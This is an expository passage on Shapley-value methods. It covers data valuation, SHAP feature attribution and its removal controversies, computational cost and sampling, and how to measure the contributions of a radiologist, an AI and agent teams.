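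With only two players, all three margins are 1. For one person and one AI, all three methods give the same difference between the players' scores, v(H) − v(A), so they always rank whichever does better alone higher, however the two perform together. The evidence that leave-one-out ranks thousands of training examples poorly is therefore not evidence against using the marginal human contribution for a pair.

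On practical tasks, Data Banzhaf's advantage was smaller than the correlations suggest. Wang and Jia compared seven valuation methods on 13 data sets. When they used the values to set how often a model saw each example in training, Data Banzhaf had the best or joint-best accuracy on 11. At finding mislabelled examples, it came first on only six, and Data Shapley clearly beat it on some of the others.

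Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, had already dropped the efficiency axiom, which they consider unimportant for machine learning. Their family of values includes Data Shapley as a special case. Dropping efficiency does little harm when the aim is to separate good examples from bad ones, because only the ranking matters. It is a serious problem for dividing a salary or a royalty, because the shares no longer add up to the amount available.

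### The same values from different games

A natural use of these values is to select training data by keeping the examples with the highest values. Published results have been inconsistent, and Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*. If v can be any function, no method that relies only on the examples' exact Shapley values is guaranteed to do better than guessing at which of two training sets would give the better model. This is because, for any list of Shapley values, there is a v that produces those values and makes one set better, and another that produces the same values and makes the other set better.

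Their example has three data owners, such as hospitals. In one version, each hospital has data on a different third of the test cases. In the other, hospitals 1 and 2 have data on the same two-thirds, and hospital 3 has data on the rest.

| Data used for training | Score if each has a separate third | Score if 1 and 2 have the same data |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 alone | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Hospital 2 alone | 1/3 | 2/3 |
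| Hospital 3 alone | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Hospitals 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Hospitals 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Hospitals 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each hospital | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A buyer who could afford data from only two hospitals could choose any pair in the first version, but should avoid the pair of hospitals 1 and 2 in the second. The Shapley values are the same in both versions, so the buyer can't use them to decide. Wang and colleagues show that leave-one-out and Data Banzhaf have the same limitation.

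The problem also arises with two players, for example when comparing two human-AI pairs on a task where guessing is right 50% of the time. In the first pair, the AI is right 90% of the time, and the person is right 70% of the time and approves everything the AI produces. In the second, a weaker AI and a weaker person correct each other's mistakes.

| | Approver | Useful partner |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70% | 60% |
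| AI alone | 90% | 80% |
| Together | 90% | 90% |
| Person's Shapley value | 10 | 10 |
| AI's Shapley value | 30 | 30 |
| Marginal human contribution | 0 | 10 |

Lowering both parties' solo performance by the same amount leaves their Shapley values unchanged, provided the joint result stays the same. An auditor who saw only the two Shapley values therefore could not tell whether the person was improving the results or doing nothing. The auditor could tell from all four performance figures, but two are enough, because subtracting the AI's solo performance, v(A), from the joint performance, v(HA), shows how much the person improved the result.

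Wang and colleagues also prove that Data Shapley selects the best data under certain conditions. One is that the data divide into good and bad examples, and replacing a bad example with a good one never lowers the score, whatever else is in the training set. In their experiments on clean data, Data Shapley's selections did about as well as a random selection, and much worse than the best of 50,000 random selections. When they flipped many of the labels, its selections came close to the best random selection or beat it. By analogy, Shapley values could safely guide the hiring of reviewers if some reviewers were better than others in every team, but would be unreliable if a reviewer's usefulness depended on what the others already knew.

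Researchers have continued to adapt data valuation. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) is a successor to *Data Banzhaf* for models that classify a case by its most similar past cases. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) proposes an asymmetric Data Shapley for markets in AI models. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) calls for more openness about valuations. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) is about how the structure of the test data distorts valuations. This last paper also concerns the choice of v, since the test data are part of v.

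### Inputs as players

Feature attribution has had a wider influence than data valuation. *Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls explainable AI the most prominent recent application of the Shapley value, mainly because of SHAP. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) to explain individual predictions.

In SHAP, v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The inputs' Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's prediction for a particular case and its average prediction. If a model gives loan applicants an average repayment probability of 60% and gives one applicant 75%, SHAP divides the extra 15 percentage points among income, age and the other inputs.

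Because SHAP's v is the model's output rather than a test score, an input gets credit for moving the prediction even if that makes the prediction less accurate. SHAP therefore measures an input's influence on the prediction, not its effect on quality.

Most models can't run with an input missing, so removing an input means replacing its value. Conditional removal uses replacement values that are likely given the remaining inputs. Interventional removal draws the replacement without regard to the remaining inputs. The two methods agree when inputs are unrelated but can differ sharply otherwise.

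Suppose a model outputs x1 and ignores a second input, x2, which is always an exact copy of x1. Each input averages 0, and in this case both are 10.

| Inputs known | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 10 | 10 |
| x2 only | 10 | 0 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |
| Credit to x1 | 5 | 10 |
| Credit to x2 | 5 | 0 |

With conditional removal, knowing x2 reveals x1 and therefore the output. This is the same game as the duplicate training examples, so x2 gets half the credit. With interventional removal, x2 gets nothing, because changing it alone would never affect the output. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by conditional removal, but to make the calculation manageable they often assumed that the inputs were independent. That assumption turns conditional removal into interventional removal, which in this example reduces x2's credit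 from half to nothing.

### The dispute over removal

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that SHAP's approximation was right and its definition was wrong, because dropping an input should mean intervening on it in the causal sense. They think that attempts to improve SHAP by making it follow its definition more closely made it worse.

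Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show how conditional removal can go wrong. They trained a simple model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten inputs. The model used only three, but conditional removal gave credit to the other seven as well. The method was also very sensitive to small changes in the data. Adding a tiny amount of noise is enough to give all ten inputs equal credit, because every patient then has a slightly different value for each input, and knowing any one value identifies the patient and therefore the prediction.

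Sundararajan and Najmi see a wider problem in that the same prediction can have many Shapley values, all based on the same axioms. They say this makes the uniqueness result for Shapley values "meaningless" as a reason for choosing any one of them. They propose Baseline Shapley, which replaces each missing input with its value in a reference case. They prove a uniqueness result for this method, but the user still has to choose the reference case.

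In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call the choice between conditional and interventional removal a catch-22. Interventional removal creates cases that could never occur. For instance, if one input is the product of two others, changing it alone produces an impossible combination that the model was never trained on. The explanation then depends partly on how the model behaves in these impossible cases. Kumar and colleagues cite an attack that exploits this. Its designers built models that discriminated illegally on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial cases SHAP uses, so that the explanations made the models look fair.

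Conditional removal avoids impossible cases, but its results depend on which inputs the analyst lists. Suppose a model uses inputs A and B, and the analyst adds C, an exact copy of B. A's chance of joining first falls from one half to one third, so A loses credit if its information overlaps with B's, even though the predictions haven't changed. Kumar and colleagues point out that if B is a protected characteristic and C is a harmless-looking stand-in for it, two fairness audits of what is effectively the same model could produce different figures.

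Defenders of conditional removal reply that an investigator may want to give credit to an input the model doesn't use. Mase and colleagues give the example of redlining, where a lender disadvantages people by race without using race as an input, because other inputs such as address carry the same information. Interventional removal would always give race zero credit, but their method, cohort Shapley, can give it a positive value. Cohort Shapley also avoids impossible cases by using only people in the data. It compares the average prediction for everyone with the average for people who resemble the person in question. Mase and colleagues expect analysts to need several measures, because "importance" has more than one meaning.

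*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) similarly argues that neither method is right in general. Interventional removal is "true to the model" and suits someone who wants to know what the model does, while conditional removal is "true to the data" and suits someone using a model to learn about the world. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes a case from blood cancer research in which conditional removal identified more of the genes that really mattered.

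This seems the most sensible answer, but it remains disputed. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the connection between a model and its game "a source of controversy". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says the choice of v is often the most consequential one in the method. It contrasts Janzing and colleagues' position with that of Aas, Jullum and Løland, who object to interventional removal in risk management because it can produce implausibly large values for closely related inputs.

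### What attributions can't predict

Many people use SHAP to find out what would happen if an input changed, such as whether a bank would approve a loan if the applicant earned more. Kumar and colleagues show why this can fail, using a one-input model whose output is 2 − (x − 1)² and averages 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so her SHAP value is +2. Any change to x would lower her output, because 2 is the highest the model can produce, yet the positive SHAP value could be read as a reason to increase x. With only one input, the SHAP value is just the output minus the average, which doesn't show which way the output would move if x changed.

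Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a much more general version in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers SHAP and every other method whose values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, and which treats inputs separately when they don't interact. Suppose someone sees only the value such a method gives an input and has to say whether increasing that input would raise or lower the output. If the model could be any of a broad class that includes ordinary neural networks, no rule can guarantee better results than guessing. This is because, for any behaviour near the case in question and any attribution, one can construct a model that has both by adjusting its outputs for distant cases. Wang and colleagues later based their result about training data on this argument.

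Bilodeau and colleagues also tested SHAP on neural networks trained on real data, since real models aren't built to be awkward. SHAP was close to random guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output, and at detecting whether the model was sensitive to an input at all. On tables of data, simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the case could do better, but on images every method they tried was about as good as guessing. The theorem does not cover linear models, where each input has a constant effect and SHAP works properly.

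*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attribution to individual inputs fails even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, but that attribution to whole groups of inputs can work. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose a model relies on one of two nearly identical inputs, and retraining produces an equally good model that relies on the other. A ranking that accurately describes each model has to change between them, so it isn't stable. A stable ranking has to either misdescribe one of the models or leave the two inputs unranked.

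Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding exactly what one needs to know and then testing the model directly, by changing the input many times and recording the output. The equivalent for a human reviewer is to compare outcomes with and without her review. This is less elegant than dividing credit according to axioms, but it measures what people usually want to know.

### Choosing v before dividing it

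The axioms determine how to divide a result only after someone has chosen v, and with a person and an AI that choice can reverse who gets the credit. Suppose a hospital's computer system sends out whatever report the radiologist signs, and she always signs the AI's draft. In terms of the earlier example, the signed text is x1 and the draft is x2, an exact copy that the system does not use. The credit can then be divided in three different ways, and the shares add up to the total in each. Interventional removal gives the radiologist all the credit and the AI none. Conditional removal gives them half each. Conditional removal with the AI first in the order, as in Frye and colleagues' asymmetric version, gives the AI all the credit.

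None of these calculations shows whether her signature made the reports more accurate, because v is the reports' content, not their correctness. Using accuracy as v would fix that, as Data Shapley does when it scores models on test cases. The hospital would still have to choose the cases, decide how serious each kind of error is, and specify what happens to a draft that nobody reviews.

Radiologists who label scans to train an AI contribute to v(A), the AI's performance without a reviewer, and data valuation methods such as Data Shapley can estimate how much each radiologist's labels added. A radiologist who checks the finished AI's drafts contributes v(HA) − v(A). The same person can do both jobs, and labeling well can reduce what she adds as a checker. If her labels raise the AI's accuracy from 80% to 90%, and she and the AI together reach 90% either way, her marginal contribution as a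 checker falls from 10 percentage points to zero.

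## The cost of computing and of estimating Shapley values

An exact Shapley value generally depends on the performance of every possible group of players, and each extra player doubles the number of groups. Two players can form 4 groups, ten can form 1,024, and thirty can form about a billion. Researchers have found several ways to avoid most of this work when a computer can score any group on request. With one person and one AI, there are only four groups to score, but measuring each score can take thousands of human decisions.

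### When exact calculation is fast

Shapley values can be easy to compute even when there are many groups, because a simple rule for v may allow a shortcut. Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, consider cities that share the income from a highway network. A group of cities is worth the total income from the roads that connect its members. Each city's Shapley value is half the income from the roads that reach it, which is easy to add up even for hundreds of cities.

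They also show that computing the Shapley value is #P-complete for weighted majority voting, where a group scores 1 if it holds more than half the votes and 0 otherwise. This means it is as hard as any problem of counting the solutions to a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, and no one knows of any such shortcut for it. Their proof adds a voter with a single vote to an existing list of voters. The newcomer decides the result only if the voters who joined before her hold exactly half of the original votes. In the cases they construct, her Shapley value is a known number multiplied by the number of ways to split the original votes equally, and counting those splits is #P-complete.

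SHAP applies the Shapley value to a model's inputs, and how hard it is to compute depends on the type of model and on how the inputs are related. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the inputs are independent, computing SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's average output. Both computations are fast for linear regression, decision trees and random forests, but #P-hard (at least as hard as the #P-complete problems) for logistic regression and for neural networks built from sigmoid units.

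Real inputs are rarely independent. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that when inputs depend on one another as they do in a data set, computing SHAP values is #P-hard even for a model that just outputs one of its inputs. They found this surprising because averaging a model's output over the same data set takes only one pass through the data. The result also means that a popular algorithm for explaining decision trees can't be repaired to give exact SHAP values quickly for every data set, unless fast algorithms exist for all #P problems.

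### Sampling random orders

When exact calculation takes too long, the usual alternative is to use a random sample of the orders in which players could join. A player's estimated Shapley value is the average change in v when that player joins, taken over the sampled orders instead of all possible orders. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2013) traces the idea to Mann and Shapley's work on voting games. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) credits Castro and colleagues with extending it to all cooperative games in 2009.

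In the example of the three adventurers, suppose the first random order is Azel, Quinn, Ren. Azel gets 0 coins, Quinn gets 600 for joining Azel, and Ren gets the remaining 400. If the second order is Ren, Azel, Quinn, then Ren gets 0, Azel gets 900 and Quinn gets 100. The averages over the two orders are 450 for Azel, 350 for Quinn and 200 for Ren. Azel's average already equals the exact Shapley value, but Quinn's should be 200 and Ren's should be 350. The estimates still add up to 1,000 coins because the credits in every order do, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual shares are right.

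How many orders are enough depends on the required accuracy. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, give a formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average of random draws can stray from its true value:

m ≥ (r² ÷ 2ε²) × ln(2n ÷ δ)

Here m is the number of orders, n is the number of players, and r is the difference between the largest and smallest possible marginal contributions. With at least m orders, the chance that any player's estimate is off by more than ε is at most δ. If v is an accuracy between 0 and 1, a marginal contribution lies between −1 and 1, so r is 2. With ten players and both ε and δ set to 0.05, the formula then gives about 4,800 orders.

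The number of players has little effect on the number of orders, because n appears only inside the logarithm:

| Players | Possible groups | Orders to sample | Scores needed for those orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 4,800 | 43,000 |
| 17 | 131,072 | 5,200 | 83,000 |
| 30 | About 1 billion | 5,700 | 165,000 |
| 1,000 | About 10^301 | 8,500 | 8.5 million |

For ten players, sampling is not worthwhile at this level of accuracy, because scoring all 1,024 groups once takes less computation and gives the exact answer. Sampling needs fewer scores only with 17 or more players. An error of 0.05, or 5 percentage points, is also large for judging a reviewer, since the Shapley value of the person who lowers the AI's accuracy to 86% is only 8 points. Reducing the permitted error to 1 point would take 25 times as many orders, about 120,000 for ten players.

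Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, so fewer orders can be enough when more is known about the game. Maleki and colleagues show that if the variance of a player's marginal contributions is at most σ², then σ² ÷ (δε²) orders are enough for that player. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and the same error and risk as before, this is 80 orders instead of about 3,000. They also propose stratified sampling, which divides a player's marginal contributions into sets of similar contributions, for example by the size of the group the player joins, and samples from each set.

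All these formulas assume that v is exact. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), a paper on choosing which retrieved passages to give a language model, uses a trained model to estimate v. Its error bound has one term that shrinks as the number of sampled orders grows and another that doesn't. If every score could be wrong by 2 points, a Shapley value could be wrong by 4 points however many orders the researchers sample. *Efficient Shapley-Based Influence Attribution in Social Networks* (2026) separates the same two kinds of error for a game in which simulations estimate v. With one person and one AI, there are only two orders, so researchers can use both and all the error comes from measuring v.

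### Shortcuts for data and models

Data Shapley, which values a model's training examples, takes especially heavy computation because each new score can mean training another model. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) analyzes sampling orders of N examples while limiting the combined error across all of them, and finds that the number of training runs grows in proportion to N² log N. A method based on group testing reduces this to N(log N)² by scoring random groups and using each score to learn about many examples at once. For 1,000 examples, ignoring constant factors, this reduces the number of runs from about 7 million to 48,000, which is still far too many for a large model.

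Ghorbani and Zou reduce the computation by leaving some orders unfinished. Additional data usually help less as a training set grows, so their method, truncated Monte Carlo, stops once the model's score is close to the score with all the data and gives the remaining examples in that order zero credit. If the first 200 of 1,000 examples bring the score that close, the method skips most of the training runs for that order.

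Stopping early when v(A) is close to v(HA) would be a bad shortcut for measuring the contribution of a person who checks an AI's work. When the AI comes first and is already right 90% of the time, the two values may be so close that the method would stop and give the person zero credit, even though the evaluator wants to measure that small difference.

A much larger saving in computation is possible for nearest-neighbour models, which classify a case by looking at the most similar past cases. Suppose a model uses only the most similar case available, and a patient has three past cases to be compared with. From most to least similar, their labels are right, wrong and right. A group's score depends only on which of its members is most similar to the patient, so the Shapley values can be calculated from the sorted list. They are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. The wrong label has a negative value because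 adding it lowers the score of a group that contains the third case but not the first.

Jia and colleagues turned this into an exact method whose running time grows in proportion to N log N, about the time needed to sort the examples. In tests on up to 10 million examples, the exact method was up to a thousand times faster than sampling orders. An approximate version was 4.6 times faster than the exact one on a set of 10 million images. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, later changed the definition of v to better reflect these models' performance, and their version was better at finding mislabelled examples on most data sets. The shortcut is less effective when similar cases count for more than distant ones. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) takes up this weighted version.

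KernelSHAP, the kernel regression method that Lundberg and Lee introduced for SHAP, estimates Shapley values by linear regression. It scores a sample of groups, then finds one number per player so that the sum of the members' numbers predicts each group's score as closely as possible. The fit gives more weight to very small and very large groups, and it must match the scores of the empty group and the full group exactly. With the right weights and every group included, the fitted numbers are the Shapley values.

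In the pair that scores 86%, for example, the person alone beats guessing by 20 points, the AI alone by 40, and the two together by 36. The solo figures add up to 60, which is 24 more than the pair's 36, so the regression takes 12 from each. This gives Shapley values of 8 for the person and 28 for the AI. For a model with many inputs, the regression uses only some of the groups, so the result is an estimate.

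### In-Run Data Shapley

In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) present In-Run Data Shapley, a method that avoids retraining. A neural network learns in many small steps, each of which adjusts the model using a small batch of training examples. The method treats every step as a separate game, in which v(S) is how much the step would have improved the model's performance on a test example if it had used only the training examples in S.

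Because each step is small, the effects of the examples in a batch nearly add up, and an example then gets about the same credit in every order. To a first approximation, the credit is

learning rate × (gradient for the training example · gradient for the test example)

A gradient is a list of numbers showing how the error on an example would change with each model setting. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The credit is positive when an adjustment that reduces the error on the training example also reduces it on the test example. By the additivity axiom, a training example's value for the whole run is the sum of its credits over the steps. A second-order version also accounts for interactions within a batch, so near-duplicates share credit instead of each receiving the full amount.

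Wang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, an early language model that took about four days to train on one processor. The first-order version took hardly any longer than ordinary training, and the second-order version took about twice as long. Both were more than 30 times faster than a straightforward implementation of the same calculation. The first-order approximation was generally within 10% of the true effect of a step, and the second-order approximation within 4%. About 16% of the training texts had negative second-order values, even though the data set had already been cleaned several times. When the researchers removed these texts and retrained the model, it needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test performance.

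The method requires the test examples before training starts, and its fast calculation works for a basic training procedure but not directly for Adam, a popular alternative. It also measures something different from the original Data Shapley, because it starts each step from the model as it actually was and doesn't account for how leaving out an example early on would have changed later steps. But it does value the examples for the model actually trained, while retraining gives an average over the models that the same procedure might have produced.

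Other recent work reduces the number of players or replaces the calculation with a prediction. *From Points to Coalitions* (2025) samples orders of groups of training examples instead of single examples. This saves time, but a player's value can depend on how the others are grouped, as it did when the AI counted as two programs. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) uses a neural model to value training data. *InfluenceNet* (Kempinski and Kachman, 2025) uses neural networks to predict the voting-power versions of the Shapley and Banzhaf values for groups of up to 50 voters. Exact values for the larger groups would have taken too long to compute, so the networks were trained on estimates based on 10,000 random samples.

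Quantum computers might also help. Burge, Barbeau and Garcia-Alfaro (2024), in *A Shapley Value Estimation Speedup for Efficient Explainable Quantum AI*, point out that doubling the precision takes four times the work with ordinary random sampling. With their quantum algorithm, it takes only about twice the work in some cases. But all these methods, quantum or not, need a v that a computer can calculate.

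### Measuring v with people

Shapley values are easy to calculate for one person and one AI. Measuring v(H) and v(HA) takes more work, because people have to make enough decisions for each estimate to be accurate.

Suppose a hospital wants to detect a difference of 2 percentage points between reviewed and unreviewed AI reports, when accuracy is about 90%. Each of the two conditions is an arm of the experiment. A common rule of thumb gives the number of decisions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm:

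decisions per arm ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

With an accuracy p of 0.9 and a difference d of 0.02, each arm needs 16 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0004 = 3,600 decisions.

This assumes that the decisions are independent, but one person's decisions tend to resemble each other because some people are more skilled or more careful than others. If each person makes 50 decisions and any two have a correlation of 0.05, the hospital has to multiply the number of decisions by 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. Each arm then needs about 12,400 decisions from about 250 people. At this correlation, however many decisions a person makes, they provide less information than 20 independent ones. An arm with human decisions therefore needs more than 180 people even if each reads thousands of scans, and few hospitals have that many radiologists.

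Some designs need fewer reviewed cases. The AI can process thousands of old cases overnight, so the hospital may already know v(A) almost exactly, and the reviewed arm then needs only half as many decisions. The hospital can also compare each signed report with the AI's draft for the same patient. Only overrides contribute to v(HA) − v(A), so differences in difficulty among cases where the two agree add no noise. If reviewers correctly override 4% of drafts and incorrectly override 2%, about 1,200 reviewed cases are enough to detect the net gain of 2 percentage points, before allowing for similarity between decisions by the same person. This comparison requires records of the drafts and a reliable way to determine the correct answers.

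These cheaper designs measure the marginal human contribution. The Shapley value also needs v(H). It adds or subtracts half of each of the four scores, so if they all come from independent arms, its variance is

Var(φ_H) = ¼ [Var v(H) + Var v(∅) + Var v(HA) + Var v(A)]

In the example where the pair scores 86%, suppose each arm has 1,000 independent decisions. The person's Shapley value is 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5.5 to 10.5. Her marginal contribution is −4 points, with an interval from about −6.8 to −1.2. The Shapley value's interval is slightly narrower, but estimating it takes twice as many arms.

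The Shapley value is also less sensitive than the marginal contribution to changes in how well the person and the AI work together. If better training raises v(HA) alone by 2 points, the marginal contribution rises by 2 points and φ_H by only 1. Detecting this smaller change in φ_H takes about four times as many decisions in total, because φ_H needs twice as many arms and twice as many decisions in each. Using the same people to measure v(H) and v(HA) can make the estimate of φ_H less precise. A sample of unusually good radiologists raises both scores, and the formula for φ_H adds them together, so the errors add up. In a test of augmentation, v(HA) − v(H), the same errors partly cancel.

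### Why people can't be rerun

Sampling methods save time by scoring the same players in many different groups, which is easy with software. *Collective eXplainable AI* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2021) estimated Shapley values for AI agents that cooperate in simple games. For each agent, the study repeatedly ran one game with a random group that included the agent and another with the same group without it. Five agents with 1,000 comparisons each would require 10,000 games. The outcomes are partly random, so more games are needed, but the agents do not tire and need not learn from one game to the next.

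A radiologist who reads the same scan twice may remember it. Once she has seen the AI's draft, she can't read the scan as though she hadn't. By the end of a long session she may be less careful, and after weeks with the AI she may have picked up some of its habits or lost practice at working alone. A hospital can reduce these problems by using different scans, different people or long breaks, but each adds noise or cost.

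The number of human decisions needed quickly becomes unmanageable as participants are added. Two radiologists and one AI can form eight groups, counting the empty one, and six of these include a person. At 12,400 decisions for each of those six, the hospital would need about 74,000 human decisions. Sampling the orders in which participants join wouldn't help, because it saves work only with many more participants.

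A computer can sometimes score groups of people from existing records, such as the teenagers' test answers in *Crowd IQ*. *Computing the Shapley Value in Allocation Problems* (2017) applies sampling to Italy's national research assessment, where a computer can also score each group without anyone repeating their research. A hospital can't do the same with signed reports, because they already reflect the AI's drafts.

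Another option is to predict how untested teams would perform from the results of tested ones. Yan, Kroer and Peysakhovich (2020), in *Evaluating and Rewarding Teamwork Using Cooperative Game Abstractions*, predict a team's performance by adding up a score for each player and a bonus or penalty for each pair of players. They tested this method on 36 software agents, which could form 7,140 teams of three. The method's prediction error was less than a tenth of the error of a model that used only individual scores, so how well the agents worked together mattered a great deal.

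But Yan and colleagues prove that results from teams of a single size don't always determine the individual scores and the pair effects. They applied their model to 7,380 professional basketball games, in which every starting line-up has five players. A hospital whose radiologists always use the AI has the same problem, since it has data only on teams of two. Its records show v(HA), but many combinations of v(H), v(A) and teamwork could produce that figure.

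Even if the hospital tests a combination it never normally uses, the score depends on how much practice the team has had. In the software experiment, agents that had trained together coordinated much better than agents from different teams. Similarly, a radiologist who has used the AI every day for three years may do badly on her first day without it but recover within a month. Either her first-day score or her score a month later could reasonably count as v(H), and if the hospital has no plans to switch the AI off, neither describes a situation that occurs.

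## What stands in for the missing person or agent

To find out how its AI would do without the radiologist, a hospital has to decide what happens to the drafts she would have read. They could wait unsent, go out unread, or be checked by a colleague or a second AI. Each baseline gives a different v(A).

Suppose the AI's drafts are right for 90 patients in 100, and the reports the radiologist signs are right for 92. If v is the percentage of patients who receive a correct report, her marginal contribution could be any of these invented figures:

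| What happens without her | Patients who receive a correct report | Her marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|
| The reports wait | 0% | 92 |
| The AI's drafts go out unread | 90% | 2 |
| A more experienced colleague reviews them | 93% | −1 |
| A second AI checks them | 91% | 1 |

The radiologist and her work are the same in every row. A hospital considering leaving her post empty while keeping its sign-off rule would use the figure of 92, while one considering ending the review of drafts altogether would use the figure of 2. The last two figures help a hospital choose who or what should do the checking.

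### The approval gate

The choice of baseline matters most when the person's only job is to approve. Suppose a radiologist signs every draft the AI writes. Let v be 1 if the hospital delivers its usual reports and 0 if it delivers none. The radiologist writes no reports herself, so v(H), the value with her alone, is 0.

| | Nothing goes out unsigned | Unsigned drafts go out automatically |
|---|---|---|
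| v(∅) | 0 | 0 |
| v(H) | 0 | 0 |
| v(A) | 0 | 1 |
| v(HA) | 1 | 1 |
| Her marginal contribution | 1 | 0 |
| Her Shapley value | ½ | 0 |
| The AI's Shapley value | ½ | 1 |

Both columns cover the same hospital and the same reports. She has never refused a draft, yet she gets half the credit in the left column and none in the right. Both calculations are correct, but they remove different things. The left column shows what would happen if she were ill and the sign-off rule still applied, while the right column shows what would happen if the hospital had dropped the rule. Her half of the credit in the left column therefore comes from the rule, and would go to anyone whose signature the computer system accepts.

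The baseline doesn't affect the difference between two reviewers who work with the same AI. Suppose 90 of 100 drafts are right, and the hospital scores 1 point for each correct report it sends, −5 for each incorrect one and 0 for each one it holds back. A reviewer who signs everything scores 90 − 50 = 40. A careful reviewer who holds back eight of the wrong drafts and three of the right ones scores 87 − 10 = 77. If unsigned drafts stay in the system, the baseline is 0 and the reviewers' marginal contributions are 40 and 77. If unsigned drafts go out automatically, the baseline is 40 and the contributions are 0 and 37. The careful reviewer is 37 points ahead either way, so the hospital needs the baseline only when deciding whether to have a reviewer at all, not when choosing between these two.

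### Taking agents out of a team

Researchers can rerun a team of AI agents without one of its members, so they can measure how much the baseline matters. Lu, Huang and colleagues did this in *Agents That Matter* (2026) for teams of four or five language-model agents with different roles. The teams worked on Minecraft crafting tasks, office tasks, research questions and programming problems. In some teams the agents worked separately or shared findings, and in others an additional agent, the orchestrator, assigned the work and wrote the final answer.

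The study compared four ways of changing an agent: removing it, asking another language model to estimate what would happen without it, giving its role to a different model, and giving it better instructions. The researchers measured or estimated how often the team succeeded with every possible set of changed agents.

The orchestrator's importance depended almost entirely on whether it was removed or its role was given to a different model. Removing it had a Shapley value of between −16 and −34 percentage points of task success, the largest loss for any agent in every team that had an orchestrator. Giving its role to a different model had a value of between −4 and +3 points. The teams needed an orchestrator, but it hardly mattered which of the two models did the job. The same may be true of a radiologist at an approval gate, who could be essential compared with having no radiologist but easy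 to replace with a locum.

Permissions can also make an agent look important. In the programming teams, only one agent could edit the solution. Partly for that reason, removing it had a value of −62 to −64 points in the teams without an orchestrator. Giving it better instructions had a value of only 2 or 3 points.

Asking a language model to predict how a team would do without one of its members took little compute but was unreliable. On the Minecraft tasks, its predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of individual cases, mostly because it predicted success for smaller teams that failed. More capable models were not consistently better. A hospital that asks its staff how things would go without a reviewer relies on the same kind of guess, though people might be better or worse at it than models.

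### Owen and Myerson values

Lu and colleagues also compared four ways of combining the results: the Shapley, Owen and Myerson values, and leave-one-out, which changes one agent and keeps the rest of the team the same.

The Owen value is a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. The groups join in random order, and all the members of one group join before the next group starts. In the earlier example of the pair that scores 86%, counting the AI as two programs, each useless without the other, raised the person's Shapley value from 8 points to 12. Grouping the two programs solves this problem, because the person then joins either before both or after both, and her Owen value is 8 again.

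The Myerson value accounts for who can communicate with whom, and counts players who aren't connected as separate teams. Suppose a radiologist and an AI can produce a report only together, and a messaging program passes the drafts between them. If v is the same with or without the program, the Shapley value gives the radiologist and the AI half each. The Myerson value gives each of the three a third, because the radiologist and the AI aren't connected without the program. For one person and one AI in direct contact, the Owen and Myerson values equal the Shapley value.

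In the experiments, the choice among these methods usually made little difference. Leave-one-out rankings had average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82 with Shapley value rankings, and leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times less computation. The main exception was the office team, in which two agents had the same job. Removing either one barely changed the result because the other could do the work, so leave-one-out gave them little credit, and the correlation with the Shapley value fell to between 0.10 and 0.50.

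The four ranking methods typically led to almost the same success rates when the researchers used them to choose which agents to change. The results varied far more between removing agents, replacing their models and improving their instructions. It also helped to measure the effect of the specific change they planned to make. If they could improve only one agent's instructions, choosing the agent whose removal mattered most led to a success rate of 44.2%, while choosing the agent whose new instructions helped most, as measured by leave-one-out, led to 48.0%. A hospital that can train only one radiologist could likewise choose badly by picking the one it would miss most.

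Lu and colleagues also examined a team of AI agents that simulates a medical consultation and found that the agents' ranking on diagnostic accuracy was almost the reverse of their ranking on medical ethics. Replacing the models behind three agents raised the ethics score by 4 points without reducing accuracy, whereas removing three agents lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points.

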